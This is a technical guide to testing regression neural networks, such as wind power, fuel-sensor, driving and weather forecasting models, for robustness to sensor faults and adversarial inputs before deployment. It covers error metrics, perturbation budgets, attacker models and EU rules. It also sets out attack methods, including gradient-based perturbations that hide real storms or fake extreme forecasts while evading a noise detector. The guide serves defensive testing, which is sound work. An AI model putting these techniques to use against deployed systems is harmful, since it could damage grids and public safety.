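# Robustness testing before deployment for safety-critical regression models fed by sensors and external data

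## Regression models that depend on outside data, and what a robustness test asks

A robustness test measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs are altered. The models covered here are regression models, usually neural networks, that output one or more continuous numbers, such as a power in megawatts or an angle in degrees, rather than a category such as "dog" or "spam". Many of them work in systems where a wrong number can do damage. Their inputs come from sensors or from data feeds supplied by another party, so the operator controls the model but often has little control over its inputs. Most methods for testing such models come from adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on learned models. That field developed around classifiers, and there has been much less research on regression.

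### Three models and their inputs

Grid operators need to know hours ahead how much electricity wind will produce. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) studied neural networks that turn predicted wind speeds into a power forecast, for single wind farms and for the whole of Germany. This weather data often comes from public sources, which hackers can corrupt, and the emerging markets for energy data may give them another way to tamper with it. Someone who can steer the forecast could make money on the electricity market or unbalance the grid.

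An engine controller needs an estimate of how much fuel has just gone into the engine. Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) built a virtual sensor for this in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*. A virtual sensor is software that estimates a quantity from the readings of other instruments, and theirs combines a time series from one sensor with a single reading from another. The concern is measurement noise, because a poor estimate affects fuel efficiency and engine safety. A deliberate attack is not very likely.

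The third case is a driving model. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which cameras and LiDARs (laser range finders) record the scene and a neural network uses the recording to decide speed and steering angle. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) attacked models that output a steering angle and an acceleration from a camera image. In one example, a change to the image too faint for a person to notice moved the predicted angle from 0.1° to 21°.

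### Clean error and attacked error

Developers normally judge a regression model on held-out data, which they set aside before training. The error on these unaltered inputs is the clean error. Two ways of computing it recur in the literature. For n predictions ŷ and true values y, the root mean square error (RMSE) is

RMSE = √[ (1/n) · Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

and the mean relative error (MRE) is

MRE = (1/n) · Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / |yᵢ|

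Take three hours of an invented wind forecast, in percent of installed capacity:

| Hour | True output | Forecast from clean input | Forecast from altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 53 | 53 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |

On clean input the errors are 3, 4 and 5 points. Their squares average 16.7, so the RMSE is 4.1 points. The relative errors are 6%, 10% and 50%, so the MRE is 22%. Most of the MRE comes from the third hour, where the true value is small. If the wind had dropped to zero, the MRE formula would have divided by zero. RMSE avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the true value, but it gives large errors extra weight because it squares them.

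The last column gives the attacked error, calculated the same way on attacked inputs. One bad hour raises the RMSE to 11.9 points and the MRE to 72%.

### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

A perturbation is any accidental or deliberate change to the model's input. Accidental perturbations include sensor faults such as drift, noise, a stuck value or missing data, and deliberate ones are attacks. If a test allowed every possible change, almost any useful model would fail, because a forecast should change when the whole weather map is replaced. A test therefore needs a perturbation budget, which is the set of input changes it allows. Papers often write the budget's size as ε (epsilon).

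The most common way to measure a change is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single input value. If a perturbation shifts four inputs by 0.1, −0.3, 0 and 0.2, its L-infinity size is 0.3. Heinrich and colleagues allowed 0.15 in rescaled units, or about 0.5 m/s of wind speed, so every value on the map could change by up to that much at once. The L0 measure counts how many inputs change, regardless of how much, so the same perturbation has an L0 size of 3. It suits cases where an attacker controls only a few of many sensors.

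A tester can also limit both the number of inputs that change and the size of the change. Collins Aerospace did this in a benchmark for *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a contest between programs that prove properties of neural networks. The benchmark's models estimate the remaining useful life of aircraft components from several hundred sensor values, and its robustness checks change 2 to 16 of those values by 5% to 40%.

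An attacker's options within the budget depend on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they know its structure and parameters. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and look at outputs, and "grey-box" covers partial knowledge. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the model's gradients (how fast the output changes with each input) to improve a perturbation step by step while keeping it within the budget. The experiments in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* suggest that a driving model is much less vulnerable when attackers do not know its architecture and training settings, but an operator may not be able to keep those secret.

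Attackers also want different things. Heinrich and colleagues sort their aims into three kinds:

- An untargeted attack makes the output as wrong as possible.
- A semi-targeted attack makes it wrong within limits, for instance by pushing it into a chosen range.
- A targeted attack makes it match a chosen value or pattern, such as a forecast that climbs steadily through the day.

Papers use "targeted" differently, so it is worth checking each paper's definition when comparing results. Zhang and colleagues call their attack targeted because it pushes the steering in a chosen direction, but it would count as semi-targeted under this scheme.

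### Why a low clean error says little

Held-out data usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a low clean error means that the model does well, on average, on inputs like those it was trained on. An altered input may be very close to one of these and still be a combination of values that never occurs in ordinary operation, so the clean error does not measure how well the model handles it.

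*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) shows that a model's error on clean data can approach zero while its error under attack grows. Suppose that the quantity to predict varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that each of m inputs carries a faint trace of it mixed with noise. The best linear model gives every input the same small weight, 1/√m. The noise then largely cancels, and the mean squared error on new data is 1/m, which goes to zero as m grows. If an attacker can shift every input by up to δ, the worst attack pushes all the inputs the same way, so that the effects add up. This moves the output by δ times the sum of the weights, or δ√m, which grows without limit as m increases. With 10,000 inputs and a δ of 0.01, the typical error on clean data is 0.01, and the attack moves the output by 1.

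The fixed δ favours the attacker somewhat. In this construction, the natural spread of each input shrinks as m grows, to about 0.014 at 10,000 inputs, so a shift of 0.01 is no longer small by comparison. If δ shrinks in proportion to the spread, the damage stays constant instead of growing. The clean error still goes to zero, so the ratio of damage to clean error still grows without limit.

Sensor faults can also cause errors without an attacker. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) corrupted the input histories of several forecasting models with simulated sensor faults and left the true values unchanged. On wind turbine data, two models had slightly lower error than a third when the inputs were clean, but the third had the lowest error of all the models compared when faults were present. On road traffic data, the model with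 the lowest clean error had the second-largest relative increase in error. Anyone choosing by clean error alone would have picked the wrong model for a plant with unreliable sensors.

### How much movement is too much

If a classifier still labels a slightly altered photograph of a dog as "dog", the attack has failed, so a tester can count how many attacks change the predicted class. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, explain that this does not carry over to regression, because a small change to the input should leave a predicted class unchanged but has to move a regression output a little. More wind means more power, for example, so a power forecast that always gave the same number would be perfectly robust but worthless. It is reasonable to require instead that similar inputs produce similar outputs, though similarity is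 a matter of degree. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training objective that encourages this behaviour.

Someone therefore has to decide how large a change in a regression model's output counts as a successful attack. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), an attack must change the output by at least θ, a number that the tester picks. Zhang and colleagues also use a preset threshold, but they report success rates at four of them, which is sensible because the same attack can succeed often at one threshold and rarely at another. For part of its work, *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) instead sorts steering angles into left, straight and right, using a threshold that domain experts recommended. This makes successes as easy to count as in classification, but it loses most of what matters to a passenger, because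 an angle just past the threshold and a violent swerve fall into the same class.

Before a pre-deployment test, the people responsible for the system that uses the model's output should set the acceptance limit, which is the largest output error that system can tolerate. For a wind forecast, the limit might depend on how much reserve power the grid operator keeps ready. Wong and colleagues do something similar when they plot the fuel sensor's errors against margins of allowable relative error. They add that accuracy typically matters more at large fuel quantities than at small ones, so one limit for the whole output range may be too crude.

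The order matters, as a second benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* shows. It tests whether a regression model that predicts how to run a power grid keeps the worst violations of the grid's physical and operating limits within an "acceptable tolerance level". Its designers adjusted that level and the size of the perturbation according to whether a simple PGD attack could easily break the model. This is reasonable for a contest, because they wanted problems of useful difficulty, but in a safety assessment it would mean choosing the pass criterion after seeing how the model performed.

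The definition of the limit should specify whether it applies to each prediction or to an average, and whether error is measured from the model's clean prediction or from the true value. In the table above, the altered forecast would meet a limit of 15 points on RMSE (11.9) but exceed it in the third hour, when it is 20 points from the true value. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from the clean prediction, which is 15 points for that hour, while Heinrich and colleagues measure the distance from the true value, which is the error the surrounding system has to handle.

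### Likely faults and the worst case

A tester can simulate the faults that the system will probably meet, such as drift, noise, gaps and stuck readings, at realistic strengths and record the model's error. Windmann and colleagues do this with eight kinds of fault and deliberately exclude adversarial attacks from the scoring. They caution that the benchmark does not estimate how often each fault occurs in service and that its scores cannot certify safety. The tester therefore needs the plant's own fault records to judge which faults are likely.

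A test can also measure the worst error that any perturbation within the budget could cause. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) defines this as the largest error over A(x), the set of all altered versions of an input x that the budget allows, averaged over the inputs. If A(x) contains only x, this is the ordinary clean error. In practice, nobody can try every member of A(x). A computed attack such as PGD finds a bad case, though perhaps not the worst one. A proved bound gives an upper limit instead, guaranteeing that no perturbation within the budget can move the output further than a stated amount.

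Random-noise and worst-case tests can give very different results for the same model. In Ribeiro and Schön's example with 10,000 inputs, shifting each input by 0.01 in a random direction moves the output by about 0.01, because the shifts mostly cancel. Shifting every input by the same amount in its worst direction moves the output by 1, which a noise test would not have revealed. Worst-case bounds can also leave out sensor failures, since a bound proved for wind-speed errors of up to 0.5 m/s does not cover a dead sensor that reports zero in a gale.

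Wong and colleagues argue that worst-case testing is useful even when no one is attacking the model. They accept that their fuel sensor may never encounter a worst-case perturbation in a real engine, but they still want a bound on the error because it works as a specification. It guarantees that the error stays below a known figure for any noise within the stated range.

### From the recommendation to a procedure

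Heinrich and colleagues conclude that deep learning forecasting models should always be tested for vulnerability to attack before deployment if their inputs come through safety-critical interfaces. Where vulnerability is high, they recommend defences such as adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs to make it less sensitive to them. They extend this advice to solar and load forecasting and to finance and insurance. Their own experiments cover only wind power, so the wider claim is an argument by analogy. The argument is fairly strong, because one kind of model they tested was fairly robust and the other very vulnerable, which suggests that an operator cannot tell without testing. But they do not specify how much vulnerability counts as high, so the acceptance limit is needed to set that threshold.

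Put into practice, and widened to take in sensor faults, the recommendation becomes a sequence of steps:

1. Write a test plan that lists the exposed inputs, the possible attackers and the acceptance limit.
2. Set the perturbation budget.
3. Run the sensor faults and random noise.
4. Run computed attacks.
5. Check that the attacks were strong enough and, where the model allows it, prove a bound.
6. Score the results.
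7. Test the model inside the system that uses its output.
8. Decide whether to add defences, and repeat the test on the defended model.

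## Planning the test: required contents, exposed inputs and possible attackers

A tester should write the plan before running any tests, because the plan defines what counts as a pass. The plan and the results together form the written assessment, which should allow someone who had no part in the test to judge whether the model was fit for service. The table lists what the assessment should contain, using an invented wind power forecast as the example.

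| Part | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Who relies on the output, for what, and in which conditions | A grid operator sets tomorrow's reserve power from it, all year round |
| Input inventory | Every input and its path from the original source to the model | Predicted wind speeds from a public weather service, over the internet |
| Attackers and faults | Who or what could change each input, and why | A trader who profits from a wrong forecast; a failed download |
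| Perturbation budgets | The changes the test allows, with the reason for their size | Up to 0.5 m/s on every wind speed |
| Attacks and faults run | Methods, settings and software versions | PGD with 100 steps; six hours of missing data |
| Acceptance limits | The largest tolerable error, and the date on which someone fixed it | 15% of installed capacity in any hour |
| Results | Clean and attacked errors, including the failures | Worst hour under attack: 20% |
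| Decision | Whether to deploy, defend or reject the model, and who decided | Rejected; retrain on attacked inputs |
| Retest events | Changes that make the results out of date | A new weather supplier |

The plan should contain everything except the results and the decision, and it should be dated before the first test run so that a reader can tell whether anyone changed the limit after a bad result. If the plan has to change, for instance because a budget turns out to be smaller than an ordinary fault, the assessment should show the old value beside the new one and give the reason.

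### What European rules and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their life. Its fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including sensor faults. Its fifth covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's outputs, including with inputs designed to make the model err. Researchers tend to use "robustness" for both, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) aims to relate the legal terms to those of machine learning. An assessment under Article 15 needs evidence on both faults and attacks, since good results on one do not establish robustness to the other.

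Whether Article 15 applies depends on how people use the model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger life and health as high-risk. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the Act's definition of "safety component". The provider must now intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and a system meant solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency does not count. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualify. A wind forecast that a trader uses to place bids is therefore probably outside Article 15, while one that a grid operator relies on to prevent blackouts could be inside it. The Act leaves road vehicles largely to separate approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply directly to a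 fuel sensor or driving model in a car.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk obligations. According to Orrick, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The compliance burden is partly due to the late preparation of technical standards, according to the recitals of the European Union regulation. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) states that the new dates nevertheless do not depend on when those standards appear. A system in service before the date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

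The standards matter because a provider who follows one gets a legal presumption of compliance, once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. The standards for Article 15 are not finished. For attacks, the relevant text is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC put out for comment in May 2026 under the number prEN 18282. Its clauses run in much the same order as a test plan:

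- Clause 6 covers the operating context and the assets to protect.
- Clauses 7 to 9 cover vulnerabilities, threats and risks.
- Clause 10 covers countermeasures, with a subclause on adversarial attacks.
- Clause 11 covers testing. It has headings for the life cycle events that trigger a test, the choice of relevant adversarial attacks, test design, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria.
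- Clause 12 covers documentation.

The part on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for limits suited to particular uses. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, openly takes the same approach. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable levels. The cybersecurity draft also lets a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable if the documentation justifies the alternative.

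CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the cybersecurity standard on 12 January 2027. Under a temporary measure in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can skip the formal vote after a positive comment round, with the comments deferred to the next version. If this draft takes that route, the first edition may differ little from the May text, so that text is already worth using to plan the test.

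The standard for faults is much further from completion. In December 2025 Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), expected Part 2 of another draft, prEN 18229, to supply the robustness rules. Part 2 was then titled "Accuracy and robustness", and comments on that version closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2025). Part 2 has since become a standard on transparency (StandICT.eu, *AI trustworthiness framework*). Robustness has moved to a new Part 5, which DIN, the German standards body, lists as a project begun on 4 August 2026, with no draft yet (*AI trustworthiness framework*). DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, which could confuse anyone searching the catalogues.

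In the meantime a tester can use the international 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, is an overview of assessment methods, which Europe adopted as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which prove a property mathematically. Part 3 has the same main title as Part 2 and covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC circulated it as a draft in December 2025.

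The Part 3 draft is the most useful of these documents for writing a plan. It requires the organisation to document the system's intended operating conditions and to start from the perturbations likely under those conditions, including their type, variability and intensity. Testers must try perturbations one at a time where possible and also in meaningful combinations, such as a drifting sensor during a gap in a data feed. They must also set the pass threshold before the assessment and justify it.

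The draft's thresholds need care with a regression model, however. If nobody sets a threshold at the start, the draft allows the developer to set it later from a baseline performance evaluation. The threshold then depends on what the model can do, when it should depend on how much error the surrounding system can tolerate. The draft also uses the drop in performance between normal and altered inputs as one of its main measures, which can favour a worse model. For example, if the acceptance limit is an error of 15 points and the largest permitted drop in performance is 5 points, a model whose error rises from 4 to 12 points fails on the drop but meets the limit, while one whose error rises from 14 to 17 points passes on the drop but exceeds the limit. The plan should therefore state the limit as an absolute error and report the drop only as extra information.

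The AESIA guide gives a good example of an absolute limit: an AI-controlled insulin pump must keep its doses within the manufacturer's recommended limits, however its inputs vary. AESIA calls this property sensitivity and considers it particularly relevant to regression. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA said it would update the guide once the amendment to the Act had passed. Its two worked examples have little to do with sensor data: one detects false reports in text, and the other helps to decide promotions.

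A buyer of a finished model may also need to test it. *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, an account of the published standard ETSI EN 304 223 by the security company HackerOne, describes security testing before release and a second round by the system's operator before deployment. The second round makes sense for models that run on outside data, because a developer cannot know every feed a customer will connect.

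None of these documents specifies which perturbations to test, and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) makes a good case that a general standard cannot. It treats robustness as a relation between the performance that should stay stable, the perturbations the system must withstand and the environment it works in. The relevant perturbations therefore depend on the use, the data and the model, and planned standards that cover all sectors lack this detail. The ISO/IEC draft similarly describes an exhaustive list of ways to specify the perturbations as impossible. For example, a limit of 0.5 m/s is a sensible starting point for wind speeds but has no meaning for a fuel sensor.

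However, a provider who chooses the perturbations can choose easy ones. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes layered standards to account for context, and sector-specific standards would limit this choice. Until sector-specific standards exist, the main protection is the written reason for each choice, which an outside reader can challenge. The reasons for choices about inputs come from the inventory.

### Tracing each input back to its source

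The simplest way to build the inventory is to start at the model and trace each input back, through every program that supplied it, to a physical instrument or a person. At each step, the value could change and a check might catch the change. The trail often leaves the operator's organisation after a step or two, but the tester should keep following it because the supplier may depend on suppliers of its own.

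For each input, the tester then asks who could change it, by how much, why, and with what knowledge of the model. The next table lists the answers for an invented wind power forecaster with three inputs.

| Input and its path | Who or what could change it | By how much | Knowledge of the model | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted wind speeds: weather service, internet, operator's database | The weather service, its own data suppliers, an intruder at any of them, a failed download | Whatever the operator's range checks let through | Full, if the model leaks or the attacker can train a close copy | Trading profit or an unbalanced grid |
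| Measured power: turbine controllers, farm network | A maintenance contractor, a faulty meter | Any value, but only at one farm | Probably none | Hiding a fault, or no aim |
| Turbines in service: staff type the number in | An insider, a typing mistake | Any whole number up to the size of the farm | Some, for an insider | Hiding downtime, or no aim |

The answers determine which tests to run. The first row requires computed attacks on every wind speed at once and tests with gaps in the data, while the third mostly requires trying wrong whole numbers. The "how much" column is only a first estimate. Setting the perturbation budget properly requires measuring ordinary error and what the checks reject.

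Inputs that share a supplier, a cable or a clock should go into one group. A tester who treats them as independent will conclude that an attacker must break into twenty sensors to change twenty readings, when one password may be enough. Grouping also helps identify shared faults, such as a power failure in one cabinet that stops all its sensors.

Even an unpublished model can leak through former staff, suppliers or backup copies, so an operator filling in the column on knowledge may overestimate how secret the model is. Unless the operator can show that the model is secret, it is safer to plan for a white-box attacker and to report black-box results separately.

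Finally, the inventory should note where on the path each change would happen, because the same tampering can be much larger at one point than at another.

### GenCast and the satellite operators

The inputs to a weather forecasting model can be traced a long way back. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google neural network that forecasts global weather. GenCast predicts each snapshot of the atmosphere from the two before it, and forecasts further ahead by feeding its predictions back in. At the resolution they used, a snapshot has 65,160 grid points and more than 5 million values.

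Nobody measures the weather at exactly those points, so a process called data assimilation estimates the values from an earlier short-range forecast and readings from satellites, ground stations, balloons, aircraft and ships. Satellites supply about 90% of the data. Nearly a hundred of them contribute, including 49 from US agencies, 14 from European ones and 3 from Chinese ones.

Outsiders could change the inputs by tampering with transmissions, breaking into a ground station or exploiting a weakness in the satellite, and an insider could sabotage the data. Imgrund and colleagues also consider a more unusual attacker, the satellite's operator, which could falsify its own readings to attack another country. The operator would not need to break in, because it is expected to supply data. The draft cybersecurity standard is aimed at "unauthorized third parties", so a test plan based on a narrow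 reading of that phrase could leave out a legitimate supplier acting in bad faith.

It is harder to say how much such an attacker could change, because the data from one satellite mixes with everyone else's. Imgrund and colleagues reasoned that an average satellite accounts for more than 1% of the error in the observations. They allowed the attacker much less, an increase in noise of at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the usual difference between the short-range forecast and the final estimate. The changes to each variable also had to average zero. The attacker had full knowledge of the model, which is realistic because developers have published the leading weather models openly.

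An attacker's possible aims include economic harm through false regional wind forecasts, public alarm through a false storm warning, and physical harm through hiding a real storm. To test false alarms, Imgrund and colleagues picked 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous centres, with a random time in 2022 for each. They altered the data from two days earlier to try to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain. On average, they reached the threshold for extreme wind or temperature with about 0.08% added noise, and for rain with less than 0.05%. At the maximum of 0.25%, they could raise the forecast by 30.7 m/s of wind averaged over 12 hours, by 24.6°C, or by 221 mm of rain in 12 hours.

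They also hid three real disasters in forecasts based on data from two and a half days before each peak. The forecast for Cyclone Amphan (2020) lost all its rain in the target region, and the storm appeared to fade plausibly over the sea. Hurricane Katrina (2005) no longer made landfall near New Orleans. The attack also removed the European heat wave of 2006, but it overshot and left parts of the North Sea region at 5 to 10°C, which a forecaster would probably have questioned. A plan should list false and missing extremes separately, because a check can catch one and miss the other. For example, an operator might run a traditional physics-based forecast whenever the AI model predicts an extreme. This could expose a false storm, but if an attack hid a real one, the operator would not run the second forecast.

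According to the study's abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. In the experiments, however, the percentage is an amount of added noise, and the attack could alter values across the entire grid. A tester who took the figure to mean "one value in a thousand" would plan for a different and probably much weaker attack.

Imgrund and colleagues then checked whether a defender could detect the attacks, using a statistical test for extra variance in the data. They assumed that the defender knew the normal amount of noise exactly, which no real defender does. The test would have caught 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks. These figures rule out detecting the attacks by the total amount of noise, but the test does not measure how the noise is arranged. A computed perturbation is not random, so a detector based on patterns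 across neighbouring points might do better.

The study's main weakness is where the attack is applied. Imgrund and colleagues changed the finished grid, whereas a satellite operator controls only readings that go into the assimilation. They acknowledge this but argue that their noise limit is conservative, and that newer systems will also use neural networks for assimilation, which would let an attacker compute changes to the readings directly. These arguments are reasonable, but Imgrund and colleagues have not shown that one satellite's data can produce the required pattern on the grid. The study establishes that GenCast is extremely sensitive to its input grid, but only estimates how easily a satellite operator could exploit this.

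Heinrich and colleagues tested their wind power models with changes of up to about 0.5 m/s in the predicted wind speeds. If those predictions come from a model like GenCast, an upstream attacker could in principle move them by tens of metres per second with changes too small to notice at the source. A range check would stop the largest shifts, but it might well let through one of 3 or 4 m/s. A perturbation budget set for an intruder in the wind power operator's own database can therefore be much too small for an intruder at the weather service.

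### FourCastNet and the narrower attacker

A single compromised data provider may control only one variable or one region. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of attacker by applying a method called WAAPO to FourCastNet, another AI weather model. The attacker picks a target weather map and searches for a change to the starting conditions that makes the forecast resemble that map. WAAPO is a white-box attack, like the one on GenCast.

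The researchers first put no restrictions on the attack. In one case, they made the 24-hour temperature forecast look more like their target, the conditions 120 hours ahead, than like the true temperatures at 24 hours. They accept that this attack is impractical, because it disturbs every variable and a meteorologist would readily spot the discrepancies. WAAPO therefore changes only chosen variables in a chosen region, and penalises values outside a set range and abrupt jumps between neighbouring points. Changing only the air temperature near the ground still altered the forecast significantly, as did limiting the changes to South America.

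FourCastNet's developers added random noise to the starting conditions and found that the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the original. This is weak evidence of robustness, even to accidental errors, because errors in individual forecasts can cancel out in the average. An assessment that includes noise tests should also report the worst single forecast.

Arif and colleagues argue that tampering is plausible, citing third-party data providers with weak security and a 2014 cyberattack on the US weather agency NOAA that compromised four websites and temporarily disrupted satellite image feeds. The attack shows that intruders can reach a weather agency, but interrupting a feed is far easier than altering it subtly. The incident is therefore better evidence for testing the model against missing data than against computed attacks.

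The two studies model different attackers, and testers should use the inventory to choose which one to imitate. A test can imitate someone who supplies part of a worldwide data set by making very small changes everywhere, or someone who has broken into a regional network of weather stations by making larger changes to one variable in one region.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Both studies assume an attacker who has the model's parameters, calculates how the output responds to millions of inputs and uses the result to choose where to make changes. A sceptical operator may object that hardly anyone does this. Criminals can steal a password, block a feed or send crude false values without any mathematics. A limited test budget might be better spent on the attacks that actually happen.

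Imgrund and colleagues accept that their attack may be beyond typical cybercriminals and expect it to suit well-resourced groups, including states. The attacker may also have to keep falsifying forecasts for days, because weather services update them continually and a single false one could soon be replaced. The attack would be much harder if developers stopped publishing their models. Black-box attacks often need at least 1,000 queries, which would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours. An attacker could instead train a copy of the model from its published forecasts, but this would also be slow because they cannot choose the inputs.

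The objection is weaker than it looks because computing the gradients is easier than getting access to the data. Both groups have put their code online, and Imgrund and colleagues ran all their experiments on one server with four graphics cards. Someone who already has access to the data, such as a satellite operator or a dishonest supplier, can download the code or hire someone with the mathematical skill. Planners should therefore identify who has access before they consider who has the skill to attack.

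Computing gradients is also useful when no attacker is expected, because the tester can use them to search for the worst error within the budget. Wong and colleagues considered the worst case worth knowing for their fuel sensor even though an attack was unlikely. The search does not show how likely that error is, so the assessment should report its size from the test and estimate its likelihood from the inventory. The decision whether to accept a severe but unlikely error comes after the test.

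A plan should include both crude tampering and computed attacks. Crude tampering is easy to simulate. The tester can replay yesterday's data, shift every reading by the same amount, or cut a feed. If any of these pushes the model's error past the acceptance limit, an attacker could cause harm without computing gradients, and the operator should fix that first. If the model stays within the limit, the tester can use computed attacks to measure how much margin is left. How extensive the tests should be depends on the system. A state might plausibly spend months attacking a national grid forecast, but is unlikely to do so for the heating controls of an office building.

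### When to repeat the test

An assessment applies to one model with one set of inputs, so the plan should list the events that would invalidate it. One is a new version of the model. The ISO/IEC draft adds moving the same network to hardware with different numerical precision, because rounding slightly changes the network's calculations. The draft recommends checking that the model still meets its thresholds after such a move. It also requires regular checks on new data from operation, more often where the risk is higher. If the model keeps learning in operation, the draft requires tests on both the old and the new data.

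Other events come from outside the model:

- The system's tolerance shrinks, for instance because the grid operator keeps less reserve power than before.
- A data supplier joins, leaves or changes its method.
- Someone publishes the model or steals it, which turns black-box attackers into white-box ones.
- Researchers publish a stronger attack. Imgrund and colleagues also tried two earlier methods on GenCast. One of them reached the threshold for extreme temperature within the noise limit, but neither did so for wind or rain, so a test that relied on them would have missed those two weaknesses.

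A change at the data supplier is the easiest to miss. For example, NOAA and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts are preparing to use AI models in their forecasting. After a weather service makes this change, wind speeds may still arrive in the same file format at the same hour, so a wind farm's operator may not notice. The supply contract should therefore require the supplier to announce such changes early enough for the operator to repeat the test.

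## Setting the perturbation budget

The tester now has to turn the first estimates in the "how much" column of the input inventory into a perturbation budget. The budget determines what a test result means. If a model stays accurate when its wind speeds change by 0.01 m/s, the tester has learned almost nothing, because ordinary measurement error is many times larger. A failure when they change by 10 m/s also shows little, because a change that size can turn a breeze into a gale, and an accurate model should respond to that.

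Falsifying a wind forecast changes a model's input but not the real wind or power output. Similarly, in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), the attacker can alter what an AI agent observes but not the true state of the environment. A model given only the falsified wind speeds cannot recover the true ones, so even a perfect model would make part of the resulting error. The budget should keep this unavoidable part small, so that the rest reflects a weakness in the model.

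One budget in the wind power study by Heinrich and colleagues is too large because the attack mostly gives the model different weather. The forecast for a single wind farm closely matched the attacker's target only when the budget reached 3.0 in rescaled units, or roughly 10 m/s. The altered wind speeds often resembled the resulting forecasts in shape, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was behaving in a physically correct way.

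### Working back from the physics

One way to derive a budget is to calculate how far the true output would move if the altered input were correct. Heinrich and colleagues did this with a power curve, which gives a turbine's output at each wind speed. They used the curve of the Enercon E-115, the most-installed model of Germany's leading turbine manufacturer from 2016 to 2018. Even at the curve's steepest point, their budget of about 0.5 m/s should change the output by no more than 10% of rated power (the turbine's maximum output). The slope there is therefore at most about 20% of rated power per m/s. In general:

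largest justified change in output = steepest slope × budget

A tester can also use this formula to check whether the budget and the acceptance limit are compatible. Suppose the limit is 15% of installed capacity and the slope is 20% per m/s. With any budget above 0.75 m/s, an attacker could push even a perfect model past the limit. Retraining would not help, so the operator would need better input checks or a second source of wind data. With a budget of 0.5 m/s, a perfect model could be off by 10 percentage points, which leaves 5 points for the real model's ordinary error and any excess sensitivity.

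The justified change depends on the curve used. The ten single farms in the study were in Australia, so the curve of a turbine popular in Germany is only a proxy for theirs. For Germany as a whole, one turbine's curve probably overstates the justified change, because turbines in different places are on different parts of the curve at any moment. The method also requires a known relation between input and output, and no simple curve links camera pixels to a steering angle.

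### Measured noise and natural variation

Without such a curve, a tester can start from the errors already present in the data. For their fuel sensor, Wong and colleagues used the noise they saw in the measurements to set the allowed change at 1% for each reading in the first sensor's time series and 0.1% for the single reading from the second. They had scaled all inputs to between 0 and 1, so these figures are most naturally read as percentages of each sensor's range.

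Noise rarely has a sharp maximum, so the tester has to choose a cut-off. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a budget of one standard deviation leaves out 32% of ordinary readings, and a budget of three leaves out 0.27%. Even with a budget of three, an input of 100 independent readings has a 24% chance of containing at least one larger error. The assessment should state the cut-off and how often ordinary noise exceeds it.

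Comparing two instruments at the same site is a common way to measure noise, but identical instruments fail in the same ways, so their agreement can make the data look more accurate than they are. In its manual on real-time checks of wind data, U.S. IOOS, the US ocean-observing programme, describes stations that carry two identical anemometers (wind speed sensors) but prefers pairs that use different technologies.

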